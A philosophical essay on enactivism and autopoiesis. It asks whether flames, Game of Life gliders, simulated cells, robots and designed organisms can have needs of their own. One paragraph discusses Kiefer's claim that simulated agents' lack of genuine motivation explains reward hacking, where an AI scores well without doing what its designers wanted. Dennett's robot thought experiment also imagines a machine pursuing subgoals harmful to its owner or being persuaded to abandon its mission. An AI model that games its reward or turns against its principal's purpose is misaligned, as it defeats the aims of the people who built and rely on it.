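Villalobos and Ward mainly dispute the claim that closure gives an organism a world to be directed at. A bacterium's sensing and movement depend on each other, forming a loop that runs through the environment. They compare this loop to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. Nothing in the loop marks one part as the target of the rest. An observer stands in the environment, between the organism's movements and its senses, and so naturally sees the organism as directed at the observer's own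 location. Similarly, whether a passing car is approaching or receding depends on where one stands.

This is a good argument against basing purpose on the sensorimotor loop, but enactivists can appeal to another loop. Di Paolo and Thompson describe a test for enabling relations that puts the metabolism and the membrane inside a closed network and leaves the sugar outside, because the sugar does not depend on the cell. The cell therefore has an inside that no observer chose. Villalobos and Ward also expressly leave out adaptivity, which gives a cell a kind of direction, since an adaptive cell counters drift toward the limits of its viability but not drift away from them. However, a torpedo also has a direction, and neither a boundary nor a direction amounts to a purpose. These replies therefore repair the enactive account of the individual but do not answer Maturana's denial of purpose.

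The observer raises a more troublesome question for Maturana's side. Villalobos and Ward write that an observer may choose a starting point in the loop to suit her descriptive purposes. If she really has purposes, at least one living thing does, and they have to explain what she has that a bacterium lacks. They might say that purposes come with language or complex brains. They think it would be outlandish to deny that many complex organisms act in ways directed toward the world. But they claim that closure does not explain how organisms do this, and they allow that enactivists might justify their view on other grounds.

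Huffermann (2025), in *Living is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, describes two ways in which biologists and philosophers have responded to Kant. Most treat purpose as a heuristic. They think of an organism as if someone had designed it, because this helps them find the mechanisms inside. Enactivists want purpose to be a real part of nature. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) recommend that they take a "Hegelian stance", after G. W. F. Hegel, who took the inner purposes of organisms more literally than Kant did. This places enactivism in a respectable tradition, but Villalobos and Ward would still want to know which feature of a cell makes its purposes real.

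Huffermann borrows an example from Godfrey-Smith that suggests an answer. A teaspoon of salt responds to water by dissolving, and a plant's roots respond by growing in a new direction. The roots do this because a pathway involving genes and hormones links the detection of water to growth, and this response helps the plant live and reproduce. Nothing like this explains why the salt dissolves. The example shows that organisms respond to things in a special way, but Maturana could accept every detail and say that the plant has a more complicated structure, which observers find useful to describe in terms of goals.

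If Maturana is right, neither machines nor bacteria have purposes of their own, so a robot lacks nothing that a simple organism has. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) uses this symmetry to answer a common criticism of AI, that the meaning of a program's behaviour is only in the observer's head. The paper argues that the same objection applies to simple organisms that follow rules. Evolution nevertheless produced beings for whom things have meaning, so the paper concludes that such meanings can develop in artificial systems too. The comparison weakens any argument that machines could never have purposes, but it does not show how to give them any, since there is no agreement yet on what evolution added.

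### Flames and storms

Villalobos and Ward's best example is a candle. The heat of the flame melts the wax, the liquid wax rises through the wick, and the heat turns it into vapour, which burns and keeps the flame hot. These steps form a closed loop, and the flame goes out if any of them fails. The flame also responds selectively to its surroundings, using oxygen from the air but not nitrogen or argon. Thompson had said that sugar becomes food in relation to a bacterium's metabolism. Oxygen stands in much the same relation to the flame, yet nobody thinks that a flame values oxygen.

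The candle is a more awkward case for enactivists than the thermostat in the polar hut, because a flame that stops burning no longer exists, while a frozen thermostat is still a thermostat. The flame keeps its form by constantly exchanging its matter, so it seems to exist "by doing", as organisms do on Froese and Ziemke's account. The comparison between a membrane and a thermostat does not exclude the flame either. A wick that draws too little wax lets the flame die, so one can judge the wick, like the membrane, without asking what any owner wants.

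Storms raise the same difficulty. In a hurricane, moist air rises and its water vapor condenses, releasing heat that makes the air rise faster and draws in more moist air from the sea. Huffermann uses a tornado as an example of a self-organized structure, one that exists only while matter flows through it. He writes that cells are structures in the sense that tornadoes are, not in the sense that transistors are. He is defending purpose in living things, but the more closely cells resemble storms, the more an enactivist has to explain why only cells have concerns.

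Froese, Karelin and Ikegami (2025), in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, make a similar point against Rod Swenson, who groups organisms with other systems that maintain themselves through a flow of energy. These include Bénard cells, the rolling patterns that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. Swenson holds that such systems tend to use up available energy as fast as conditions allow. Froese and colleagues object that an organism that always did this would soon die. Swenson does treat living things as a special case, because they draw on stored energy to reach resources elsewhere.

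Unlike a flame, a mouse can use stored energy to reach a distant resource. A robot that uses the last of its charge to reach a socket does the same, so if this ability created needs, some existing robots would have them.

Enactivists usually appeal instead to adaptivity, which a flame lacks because it has no mechanism that detects its decline and reverses it. But an engineer could supply one. Suppose an oil lamp burns in a box with an air vent, and the flame's heat drives a small generator. The generator powers a sensor and a motor that open the vent whenever the flame weakens. The flame and its regulator now keep each other going. The regulator even responds to the flame's own condition, whereas a bacterium's sugar receptor may not respond to the bacterium's. Most people would still not feel that the lamp needs air in the way a mouse does.

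| | Do its processes keep one another going? | Does it exist only while active? | Does it make its own parts? | Does it correct its own decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat in the polar hut | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | Only the vapour it burns | No |
| Lamp with a vent | Yes | Only the flame does | Only the vapour it burns | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

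The bacterium differs from the lamp most clearly in that it makes its own parts. A cell builds its own membrane and enzymes, whereas someone else has to make the lamp's wick and sensor. Enactivists can fairly reply that their definition required self-production from the start, and that the flame and the lamp never met it. This answers the counterexamples, but it does not yet explain why making one's own parts should matter so much if neither closure nor selective response nor regulation creates a norm by itself. Villalobos and Ward ask for this kind of explanation. They allow that several conditions might be enough together, but they want to know what the combination adds.

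As the lamp shows, building a machine with needs takes more than making its activity depend on power or adding a regulator that keeps the power on. If the enactive reply to the candle is correct, the machine would also have to produce the parts that do the regulating, but if the reply fails, even that would not give it needs.

### Whether meaning makes a difference

Froese and Taguchi agree with other enactivists that things matter to living beings because their existence is precarious. But they question how this mattering can affect behavior. A bacterium swims toward sugar because molecules bind to its receptors and the receptors affect its flagella. If that account is complete, the fact that sugar is good for the cell has no effect on how it swims. Froese and Ziemke had argued that Parisi's robot would behave the same if its hunger signal were called A. The bacterium's behavior seems equally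 independent of what sugar means to it, a problem Froese and Taguchi call the impotence of meaning.

An enactivist might answer that meaning belongs to the organization of the whole organism, so it is not a separate cause. Froese (2023), in *Irruption Theory*, replies that this only moves the problem to a higher level, since everything the organization does can be described without mentioning norms. In the 2025 paper, Froese and colleagues discuss a man called Sid who climbs a hill because he wants to. If the way his bodily processes constrain one another is enough to get him up the hill, his wanting to reach the top seems superfluous. They propose that any theory of purpose should meet the Participation Criterion, which requires that measurement could, at least in principle, distinguish behaviour with a purpose from behaviour without one.

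Froese and Taguchi think that no theory can meet this demand if nature is deterministic, so that the state of the world at one moment fixes the next. They propose that living things are physically indeterminate at the scale of whole organisms, which leaves room for meaning to affect what they do. Determinism also troubles them because Jonas based concern on the idea that an organism's existence is its own doing. They doubt that an organism could be said to *do* anything, rather than undergo it, if every event were settled in advance.

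*The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* describes a possible test of this in its replies to reviewers. A living thing must pass through one of two identical slits in a wall. According to the paper, nobody could predict its choice on a given trial, however simple the organism and however much the experimenter knew about it. A reliable method of prediction would count heavily against the paper's view. Failure to predict the choice would be weaker evidence in its favor, because random molecular motion or some unmeasured detail might be responsible. The experiment also tests the wrong thing. If the slits are identical, it makes no difference to the organism which one it takes, so an unpredictable choice would be evidence of indeterminacy but not of meaning.

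Froese later developed the proposal into irruption theory, on which an agent's motives show up as increased unpredictability in its body. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* states the theory as three axioms:

- An agent's motives, as such, make a difference to the material basis of its behaviour.
- Nobody can measure *how* they make this difference.
- The material basis does not fully determine what the agent does.

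*Irruption and Absorption* acknowledges that its claims come close to the libertarian view of free will, according to which people are free only if physical causes leave some of their choices open. Its example is someone who stretches to relieve a stiff back. If the desire to relieve the stiffness makes a difference in its own right, some of the changes in the body cannot be derived, even in principle, from all the earlier observable material causes.

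This is a lot to accept. On some interpretations, quantum physics leaves individual outcomes open, and Froese and colleagues suggest that organisms amplify these small quantum events. But quantum physics gives the probability of each outcome. If motives increased the fluctuations beyond what the physical conditions would produce, those probabilities would be wrong for living bodies. Froese and colleagues say their proposals about how purpose shows up in measurements are speculative, and accept that the many sources of noise in an organism would make the effect hard to isolate.

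It is also odd to look for meaning in unpredictability. If food matters more to a hungry animal than to a full one, we would expect the hungry animal to seek it more reliably. Froese could answer that the animal's overall behaviour might be orderly even while the underlying processes fluctuate, but the theory would then need to explain how unpredictable fluctuations produce behaviour that makes sense.

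Many philosophers would reject the problem instead of accepting what a solution requires. A sealed bottle bursts because the gas inside is hot. The movement of the molecules also explains why it bursts, but the heat still makes a difference because it consists in that movement. The value of sugar to a bacterium might likewise consist in what sugar does for its metabolism, which certainly makes a difference to the bacterium. Froese would object that heat involves no norms, so the comparison leaves out what he wants to explain. The comparison does leave this out, but it removes the special worry about determinism. Barrett and Maturana's doubt about whether the relation between sugar and metabolism is a norm at all remains.

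If Froese and Taguchi are right, a machine could build and repair itself and be able to die, yet its needs would still not influence a deterministic controller. Engineers design digital hardware so that small physical fluctuations do not change its results, which on this view removes the indeterminacy through which meaning could affect behavior. Adding randomness would not be enough. One reviewer imagined an artificial agent that makes its decisions by quantum processes without understanding what they mean, and Froese and Taguchi agreed that this example shows indeterminacy is insufficient. They leave the sufficient conditions to future research, so an engineer who accepted their argument would rule out ordinary computers but would not know what to use instead.

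## What precariousness requires, and whether a simulation can have it

Nearly all enactivists require a living thing to be precarious, though few follow Froese and Taguchi in requiring it to be unpredictable. A living thing can be precarious in several ways. A cell can burst, one of its reactions can stop for lack of a catalyst, or it can run out of fuel. A bacterium faces all these dangers at once, but a simulated system may face only some of them.

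### A pattern that can fall apart

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life in 1970. Despite its name, it has no players. It is a cellular automaton on a grid of squares, each of which is either on or off and has eight neighbours. All the squares change together, step by step, according to two rules:

- A square that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise it goes off.
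- A square that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

The rules refer only to squares, but larger patterns appear on the grid. The most famous is the glider, which consists of five squares that are on. Three form a row, the fourth sits above the right-hand end of the row, and the fifth sits diagonally above and to the left of the fourth. After four steps the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal. The squares themselves stay put, and the glider travels like a wave as squares switch on ahead of it and off behind it. It therefore keeps its form while its material changes, and Jonas described organisms in much the same terms.

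A glider is easy to destroy. If someone switches off its topmost square, the other four turn into an unchanging ring of six squares within three steps. This destroys the glider but leaves every square of the grid in place.

Gliders also form without help. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer started from random patterns and explained how the density of gliders changes as they form, persist and perish. Froese and Ziemke wanted engineers to prepare conditions in which an agent could form itself. Gliders fit this aim better than any robot does, because Conway wrote rules only for individual squares.

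### Three kinds of fragility

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They argue that each kind depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge and would disintegrate without upkeep. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) similarly describes precarious processes as ones that have to produce and maintain themselves rather than being given.

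Systemic fragility concerns the individual as a whole. An individual can have it only if its identity emerges from some underlying material into which it can decay. The glider has this fragility because losing a single square from its pattern can destroy it. The squares themselves don't, because the grid is defined so that every square exists at every step.

One way to understand processual fragility is Di Paolo and Thompson's condition that a process must stop or run down without the rest of its network. Any one of the glider's five squares would switch off at the next step if it were alone on an empty grid, but together they keep the pattern going indefinitely. In this sense the glider's processes are fragile, although the rules behind them cannot wear out. The laws governing a cell's reactions never wear out either, but the enzymes those reactions depend on do.

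Thermodynamic fragility concerns energy. The chemist Ilya Prigogine used the term "dissipative structure" for something that a flow of energy or matter maintains. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) contrasts such structures with inert ones, which merely resist decay. Conway's rules include nothing that corresponds to energy, so switching a square on uses nothing up, and a glider on an empty grid travels forever without taking anything in. A bacterium without food eventually starves, even if nothing disturbs it. If anything can be bad for a glider, it is a collision.

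Anyone who calls a system precarious therefore also has to say what its definition takes for granted. The conditions for autopoiesis can be just as easy to meet. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that the glider and the block, a square of four cells that never changes, both meet Maturana and Varela's conditions. In Beer's analysis, the block qualifies because staying on is a process with its own causes. Each of the four cells has three neighbours that are on, and they keep it on.

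### Limits that follow from the organization

A modeller can make anything mortal by decree. If a program deletes a simulated cell whenever its energy falls below 20, the cell has a limit because somebody typed a number. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, call this kind of limit extrinsic. An intrinsic limit follows from the processes that hold the individual together, and they worked one out for the glider in four steps:

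1. They listed the glider's processes. A process takes a patch of nine squares and determines whether the middle one comes on, goes off, stays on or stays off.
2. They drew a link wherever the result of one process helps to trigger another. Allowing for whatever might lie next to the glider, they found 352 processes and 5,912 links. Of these processes, 32 only receive links, and these belong to waste that the glider sheds.
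3. From the network they recovered the 16 forms a glider can take, which are two shapes in four orientations, each with a mirror image. They also recovered the disturbances that turn one form into another without destroying the glider.
4. All other disturbances are fatal, so these mark the limit.

The calculation covers 78 squares, which include the glider, the squares around it and a further layer. The outer layer matters because the glider is about to move into its surroundings. These squares have 2⁷⁸ possible arrangements. About 144 million billion of them have a glider at the centre, but the glider survives the next step in only about 183 thousand billion. If all surroundings were equally likely, a glider would have about one chance in 786 of lasting another step. Gliders usually do much better because most of the grid empties as a game goes on.

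Beer and colleagues acknowledge that this limit, though nobody programmed it in, still depends partly on the observer. They treat any disruption of the organization as the end of the individual. If they allowed an individual to survive a disruption by re-forming immediately, the limit would be in a different place. Suppose someone switches off one square of a block. The other three squares each have two neighbours that are on, so they stay on. The switched-off square has three, so it comes back on. One block has perished and another has replaced it under the strict criterion, but under the lenient one the same block has healed.

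The glider also lacks adaptivity. It is on the edge of its viability set when the next step will destroy it, so by then it cannot turn back. The squares in the outer layer partly determine whether it is on the edge, but they do not affect it until later. Beer and colleagues contrast the glider with organisms as Di Paolo describes them, which can tell whether they are approaching the edge or moving away from it. They add that in other models a system can behave adaptively without detecting exactly where its limits lie.

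### A flat battery and a stored program

In Beer and Di Paolo's terms, the identity of a robot with a flat battery is hardwired, because its maker determined it by assembling the parts. The robot can rust, but nothing it did while running delayed the rust. Its activities do depend on one another, since it needs charge to reach the charger and must reach the charger to get charge. But it needs a flow of energy only to operate, and its body is an inert structure that lasts without one.

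Dormant organisms complicate this contrast. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, point out that some organisms can revive after their metabolism has almost stopped. A dried spore is rather like the robot, intact and idle until someone supplies what it lacks. If surviving a shutdown shows that the robot has nothing at stake, the same would seem to be true of the spore.

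A dormant spore and a recharged robot differ in what they can resume. The spore's own earlier metabolism, or its parent cell's, made the structures that survive dormancy, and the spore can start making such structures again. McShaffrey and colleagues cite evidence that dormant yeast dies when it loses the ability to express its genes, which it needs to make proteins. The robot can resume driving, but it never made its own parts. Jonas's claim that an organism exists only while it is going is therefore too strong. An organism can pause, but it has to remain able to resume producing itself.

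A stored program resembles the cell less than the robot does. No process is under way in a file, and the file does nothing to preserve itself. The disk that holds it may fail, but that is a weakness of the disk, and a copy of the file elsewhere will still work.

| | Can it decay into the material it emerged from? | Do its processes depend on one another? | Does its continued existence take energy? |
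|---|---|---|---|
| Active bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glider | Yes | Yes, but the rules cannot fail | Not within the Game of Life |
| Robot with a flat battery | No, its maker assembled it | Only while it runs | No |
| Stored program | No | None are under way | No |

Running the program does not make the glider thermodynamically fragile. The computer needs electricity, but a simple program that updates every square in turn uses roughly as much for an empty grid as for one with a glider on it. If the computer saves the grid before shutting down, the glider can continue from the next step a year later.

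### The 1974 automaton and its missing rule

In Varela, Maturana and Uribe's automaton, catalysts turn pairs of substrate particles into links, the building blocks of the membrane. Links bond into chains only at obtuse angles, stay in place once bonded, and eventually decay.

The angle rule can delay the formation of a membrane. A badly placed link may block the last gap in the chain until that link decays and its neighbours can bond to close the loop. None of the reactions refers to a membrane or to repair. The demonstration was meant to show that both could result from particles following local rules.

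In *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis* (1997), McMullin and Varela reported that the published rules had left out an interaction the automaton needs, called chain-based bond inhibition. It prevents loose links from bonding with one another near an existing chain. Without it, links inside the cell can join up and become stuck, leaving none free to plug a gap in the membrane. With the interaction restored, self-producing cells emerged spontaneously in the new model and persisted. The basic result therefore held up, but for 23 years the published description was an inadequate account of what self-production took, even in this tiny artificial chemistry.

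Even with the extra rule, the automaton's catalyst never decays, and no reaction produces it. The membrane keeps the catalyst close to the links it makes, but the catalyst would exist without the membrane. So the simulated cell makes and repairs its boundary, but its catalyst, which is essential to this process, is hardwired, whereas a bacterium has to make its own catalysts.

Ono and Ikegami closed much of this gap in *Model of self-replicating cell capable of self-maintenance*. In their simulation, chemicals catalysed their own reproduction, and some repelled one another. The chemicals gathered into cell-like structures that kept renewing their membranes, and some of these structures divided.

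### Holes in a membrane

Bourgine and Stewart's model reduces self-production to two opposing processes, decay and repair. Molecules called B plug holes in the membrane, but they can escape if too much of the membrane is missing, so repair becomes harder when the damage is greatest.

A simple calculation, which is not Bourgine and Stewart's own, shows how this can create a limit that nobody sets. Let *h* be the fraction of the membrane that is missing. Intact membrane decays at a rate *k* and produces B at a rate *p*. Suppose that a fraction 4*h*(1 − *h*) of the B molecules repair a hole. When there are few holes, B rarely meets one, and when there are many, most of it escapes. Then

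rate of change of *h* = (1 − *h*)[*k* − 4*ph*(1 − *h*)].

If *k* is 0.64 and *p* is 1, decay and repair balance when *h*, the fraction of the membrane that is missing, is 0.2 or 0.8. A cell missing half its membrane recovers until only a fifth is missing, but a cell missing more than four-fifths keeps losing membrane until none is left. The 0.8 limit does not appear in the equation, but it depends on rates the modeller chose.

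Much more detailed simulations can lack this kind of limit. McShaffrey and colleagues describe a model of *E. coli* by Skalnik and colleagues that simulates how whole colonies respond to antibiotics. It tracks the integrity of each cell wall, and a cell dies when a hole passes a critical size. But the modellers set that size, and they build the cell's existence into the program from the start. We can learn far more about real bacteria from this model than from Bourgine and Stewart's sphere, but the sphere is the better example of something that has to hold itself together.

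Bourgine and Stewart's model shows how a cell can maintain itself, but not how its organization first arises. *A Hybrid Off/On-Lattice Model of Emergence and Maintenance Autopoiesis* (Wang, Doursat and Bourgine, 2014) later modelled both the formation and the maintenance of a cell. *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Bourgine's course abstract, proposes a broader definition of autopoiesis, in which the network must regulate "the boundary conditions necessary for its ongoing existence". It does not specify a membrane or any particular chemistry.

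### Movement as a result of repair

Ikegami and Suzuki's simulated cell moves toward richer substrate as its membrane breaks and re-forms. In *From a homeostatic to a homeodynamic self* (2008), they compare this kind of movement with Ashby's ultrastability. One of their models replaces Ashby's random search for new settings with the shape of the membrane, and another replaces it with chaotic changes in a population. They argue that sensing and movement can emerge from self-maintenance, without a designer adding separate sensors and motors.

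The simulation shows that a cell can climb a gradient without a controller that represents food or chooses a direction, but not that the cell moves *in order to* feed. If a substance affected the membrane as substrate does but disabled the catalyst, the cell would presumably move toward it until it could no longer make repairs. Real bacteria can also be fooled, so this does not rule out a need for substrate, but it means that climbing the gradient is not evidence that the cell responds to its own condition.

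A more recent experiment, reported in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, interferes with upkeep directly. It uses growing neural cellular automata, grids in which a small neural network updates every square to form patterns that can regrow after damage. Small changes continue throughout a pattern even when it looks settled, and suppressing some of them made recovery worse. The paper calls this an empirical analogue of precariousness. The result supports the claim that continuing activity helps the pattern recover, but it does not show that the pattern needs this activity to exist. The neural network is also hardwired, like the catalyst in the 1974 automaton, so it would exist even without the pattern.

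### Instance or description

None of these programs contains a real membrane, but whether they contain self-producing systems is harder to settle. Even enactivists disagree, partly because the definition of autopoiesis specifies relations among processes but not materials.

Someone who thinks organization is all that matters can accept the definition as stated. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, values it for describing a cell independently of the molecules that compose it. Poledna (2025), in *Über Leben*, likewise holds that a form of organization among processes, rather than any particular substance, distinguishes living things. On this view, a pattern on a grid meets the definition if it really has that organization, however simple the pattern is.

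A simulated abacus really does add, because addition depends only on how the states of a device relate to one another. Autopoiesis as Varela defined it seems closer to addition than to wetness, which depends on water, so the usual objection that a simulated storm gets nobody wet may not apply to it. The storm comparison also fits some simulations better than others. The 1974 automaton represents a cell, so one can ask what the model leaves out. That question doesn't arise for a glider, because a glider doesn't represent anything.

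Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues add that any process in an organism that reliably determines a response should be formally describable. If so, a program could in principle reproduce all such processes. But a perfect description would reproduce them too, so this does not settle whether the program is an instance of those processes.

Gaul's own view supports simulated needs less than his formal work might suggest. He denies that autopoietic systems have any special metaphysical status. He thinks the right account of an organism's organization is the one that a community of observers finds useful and scientifically acceptable. He rejects the block as a model of *E. coli* because it predicts the bacterium's behavior poorly. This view makes the boundary between instance and description less important, but it applies to real cells as well as simulated ones, whereas enactivists wanted a bacterium's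 needs to hold regardless of what its observers found useful.

Those who think real matter is required can cite Maturana and Varela, who called autopoiesis "in the physical space" necessary and sufficient for life (quoted in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*). Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, accepts this criterion and concludes that programs cannot be alive. But the criterion applies only to life, and Thompson and Stapleton allow other kinds of autonomy, so it would take a further argument to show that a pattern outside physical space could not have norms.

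Thermodynamics may supply that argument. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) derives norms from thermodynamic precariousness and draws on an account by Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues in which a system with basic autonomy must have an active boundary and a way of converting energy. It also adopts the philosopher Mark Bickhard's distinction between a candle flame, which sustains itself in only one way, and a bacterium, which can switch to a different process when conditions change. Bickhard calls this ability recursive self-maintenance. On this view norms require real energy but also something more, since a flame converts energy and has no norms.

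Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that living agents use "mortal" computation, in which thinking cannot be separated from the physical processes that carry it out. He believes that simulated agents have no true motivation of their own, and that this lack predicts reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. But reward hacking is weak evidence for his view, because it can also happen simply because a reward is an imperfect measure of the designers' aim. Animals exploit imperfect signals too, as rats do when they work for saccharin.

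A defender of simulations could add energy to the Game of Life, so that switching a square on uses one unit and patterns have to collect units from the grid. A glider could then starve. An opponent might object that a programmer can always top up the supply, but a cow needs food even though a farmer can feed it.

A better objection is that these units do no physical work. A bacterium breaks down sugar for energy and uses some of that energy to repair the machinery that breaks down sugar. On the computer, the power supply drives every update, including the ones that record a glider's starvation, and nothing the glider collects helps keep the processor running. The simulated energy loop exists physically only as a sequence of changing numbers. For the loop itself to be physical, events on the simulated grid would have to affect whether the computer received power.

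## Whether a need given by a designer can become the system's own

An engineer could wire a computer so that it loses power whenever a creature simulated on it fails to find food. The creature would then have something physical at stake, but only because the engineer arranged it that way. Many people would conclude that the need is the engineer's rather than the creature's.

Philosophers also call an extrinsic purpose "derived" because it comes from someone else's purpose. The claim that designed needs stay derived can mean two things. It can mean that a need is derived because somebody put it there, which nothing that happens later can change. Or it can mean that a need is derived because, as the system works now, its standard of success depends on somebody outside it.

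The two readings give different answers about the laying hen's need for extra calcium. Her wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, lays perhaps a dozen eggs a year. Breeders have raised this to around 300, and each shell takes about two grams of calcium. If her feed contains too little, her body draws calcium from her bones, which may then break. The need is derived by origin, because breeders gave it to her for their own profit. But her own bones weaken when it goes unmet, even if the farmer no longer cares about eggs.

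Breeders started with an animal that already had needs, so the hen cannot settle the question for a machine that somebody builds from nothing.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that anyone who dismisses a machine's purposes because of their origin would have to dismiss human purposes too. In 1987 he asked readers to imagine that they wanted to see the twenty-fifth century and could get there only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule would need power and protection the whole time. A fixed installation might provide both, but it could not move if somebody decided to build a road through it. It would be safer to put the capsule inside a giant robot that finds its own energy and walks away from danger.

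The sleeper has to build the robot to make its own plans, because nobody will be awake to steer it. The robot may have to compete for energy with other robots on similar missions, or form alliances with them. It will adopt subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century or turn out badly for the sleeper. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. People who think that no artefact has purposes of its own must say that this robot only seems to plan and decide, because everything it does derives from the sleeper's wish to survive.

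Dennett then applied the same reasoning to humans. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines for their genes, since natural selection shaped bodies that were good at passing genes on. If serving something else's survival makes the robot's purposes derived, human purposes are derived as well. Dennett thought that selection favours some designs over others for reasons we can work out afterwards, as when we say that a wing is for flying, but he did not think that genes want anything or that selection has foresight. He concluded that human purposes are real, and that they derive from natural selection just as the robot's derive from the sleeper.

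Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed his claim that human purposes derive from natural selection as too radical to take seriously, although the biology behind it was not controversial. It is less clear that "derived" means the same thing for people as for the robot. The sleeper has a purpose that the robot can serve or work against, but natural selection has no such purpose, so a hungry person is not carrying out anyone's wishes. Dennett welcomed this because the chain of derived purposes can then begin without a mind. But a critic can reply that if a purpose can be real without a mind behind it, human purposes are original and only the robot's are derived.

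Dennett's argument challenges the reading that relies on origin. Anyone who thinks being engineered disqualifies the robot has to explain why being shaped by natural selection does not disqualify a person. The reading that relies on present organization does not face this problem. If the sleeper died in 2100 and the robot carried on without detecting the death, it would no longer be serving its purpose. If all it does is keep a capsule cold, nothing seems to be left that could go badly for it. That is less obvious if it has spent decades making replacements for its own worn parts and would fall apart if it stopped. Dennett did not say which kind of robot he had in mind, since his argument did not depend on it.

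### Functions from selection

Dennett relied on an account of function that the philosopher Ruth Millikan set out in 1984. Roughly, a part's function is whatever earlier copies of it did that explains why such parts still exist. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals with hearts left descendants because of the pumping. The account can also explain malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

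On a selection-based account, a machine can fairly easily qualify as having a function. If a program breeds robot controllers by copying those that get the robot to its charger in time, recharging explains why the later controllers exist, so it could count as their function even though an engineer wrote the scoring rule.

Froese and Ziemke object that biologists who explain goals by selection treat organisms and feedback devices alike, as things that merely behave as if they had goals. They doubt that this approach can explain what makes a goal an agent's own. A mechanism's history can explain how it arose, but two mechanisms with very different histories may now do the same thing for the same system. Froese and Ziemke also adopt Thompson's point that natural selection presupposes organized individuals that reproduce. Something must have kept itself going before selection could act on it,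 so if the earliest cells needed anything, the need did not come from selection.

Millikan considered what would follow if molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a living person. She accepted that the double would have no beliefs or intentions, and that its heart would have no function in her sense, because it would have no ancestors. Yet the double would die within days without water, like anyone else. This suggests that needs and functions are different, and that someone could hold that a heart's function depends on its history while a body's needs depend on its present state.

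A selection theorist could reply that death is bad for the double only by a standard borrowed from real people. That is close to Barrett's doubt about whether a limit can create a norm, but history does not remove the doubt, because a person's ancestors having survived does not make survival good for that person either.

### A bacterium with a designed genome

In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States announced a bacterium called JCVI-syn3.0, with a genome that they had designed and made. It has 473 genes, fewer than any other organism then known to grow on its own in the laboratory. They worked from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of goats, in several stages:

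1. They tried to design a minimal genome from what biologists already knew about its genes. This did not produce a living cell.
2. They disrupted genes throughout the genome to find out which ones the bacterium could lose.
3. They built a reduced genome from synthetic DNA in eight segments, and tested the segments separately.
4. They put the finished genome into a cell of a related species. That cell's machinery read the new genes, and its descendants became JCVI-syn3.0.

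The result divides about every three hours, compared with about one hour for JCVI-syn1.0, an earlier synthetic version with 901 genes.

Design alone doesn't seem to make a need derived. It is hard to believe that this bacterium's need for glucose belongs to the institute, because its metabolism stops without fuel exactly as a wild bacterium's does. The designers even made the need more pressing by removing genes for using other sugars, so the cell has fewer alternatives to glucose than its ancestor had. Like the hen's need for calcium, this need is known to come from humans, but the organism bears the consequence if it isn't met.

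The researchers also did not know precisely what 149 of the 473 genes did. They kept them because cells without them died or grew too slowly. The designers cannot have assigned these genes their jobs in the cell, since they could not have said what those jobs were. The genome of JCVI-syn1.0, by contrast, included "watermarks", stretches of DNA that encode the names of researchers and a few quotations. These identify the genome as synthetic and do nothing for the cell. The same designers may put a watermark and a gene for a membrane protein in the same molecule, but only the watermark's purpose comes entirely from them.

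This is good evidence that a designer's intervention does not turn a living thing's needs into somebody else's. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the genes had evolved in wild bacteria, the designers mostly chose what to leave out, and the genome needed a living cell to get started. A follower of Millikan can say that the functions came from the goat parasite.

### Functions from upkeep

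Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed an account of function in 2009 that looks at how a system maintains itself and not at its species' past. On their organizational account, a part has a function if three conditions hold:

- The part contributes to maintaining the organization of the system.
- That organization in turn produces or maintains the part.
- The system has distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

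The heart qualifies because its pumping feeds the tissues and the rest of the body keeps the heart alive. The thumping sound it makes does not help maintain the body. The condition about distinct parts excludes a candle flame, which sustains itself but does not produce different structures with different roles.

A robot's wheels help keep it running by carrying it to the charger, but the robot doesn't make or repair them. On this account, the wheels have a function for whoever uses the robot but not for the robot itself. If the robot made its own replacement wheels and needed its wheels to fetch the material, the wheels would meet the first two conditions regardless of who drew up the design.

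The account has trouble with a heart that has stopped pumping. Such a heart no longer contributes to anything, so, strictly applied, the account gives it no function to fail at. Defenders have to appeal to what the body still requires from an organ of that type. Ovaries and sperm are also a problem, because they do not keep the animal alive. Mossio and his colleagues answer that parents and offspring together form a larger self-maintaining system. This would also cover the octopus that starves while guarding her eggs, but it moves the standard from the individual to the lineage and so makes some of the species' past relevant again.

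The organizational account requires some history, since today's heart exists partly because of yesterday's pumping. But this is the history of one system's upkeep, which can begin after the designer has finished, so a system could come to have functions it lacked when it was assembled. The synthetic bacteria went through such a change. Just after the transplant, the cell still consisted of proteins specified by the recipient's old genome. Thirty divisions dilute those proteins about a billionfold, and by then the new organization has made practically every protein in the cell.

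### Three questions about present organization

Enactivists' objections to robots suggest a way to find out whether a need still depends on a designer. They yield three questions:

1. Could someone change the target without anything in the system failing?
2. Does the system cease to exist when its activity stops?
3. Is the regulator among the things that the system maintains?

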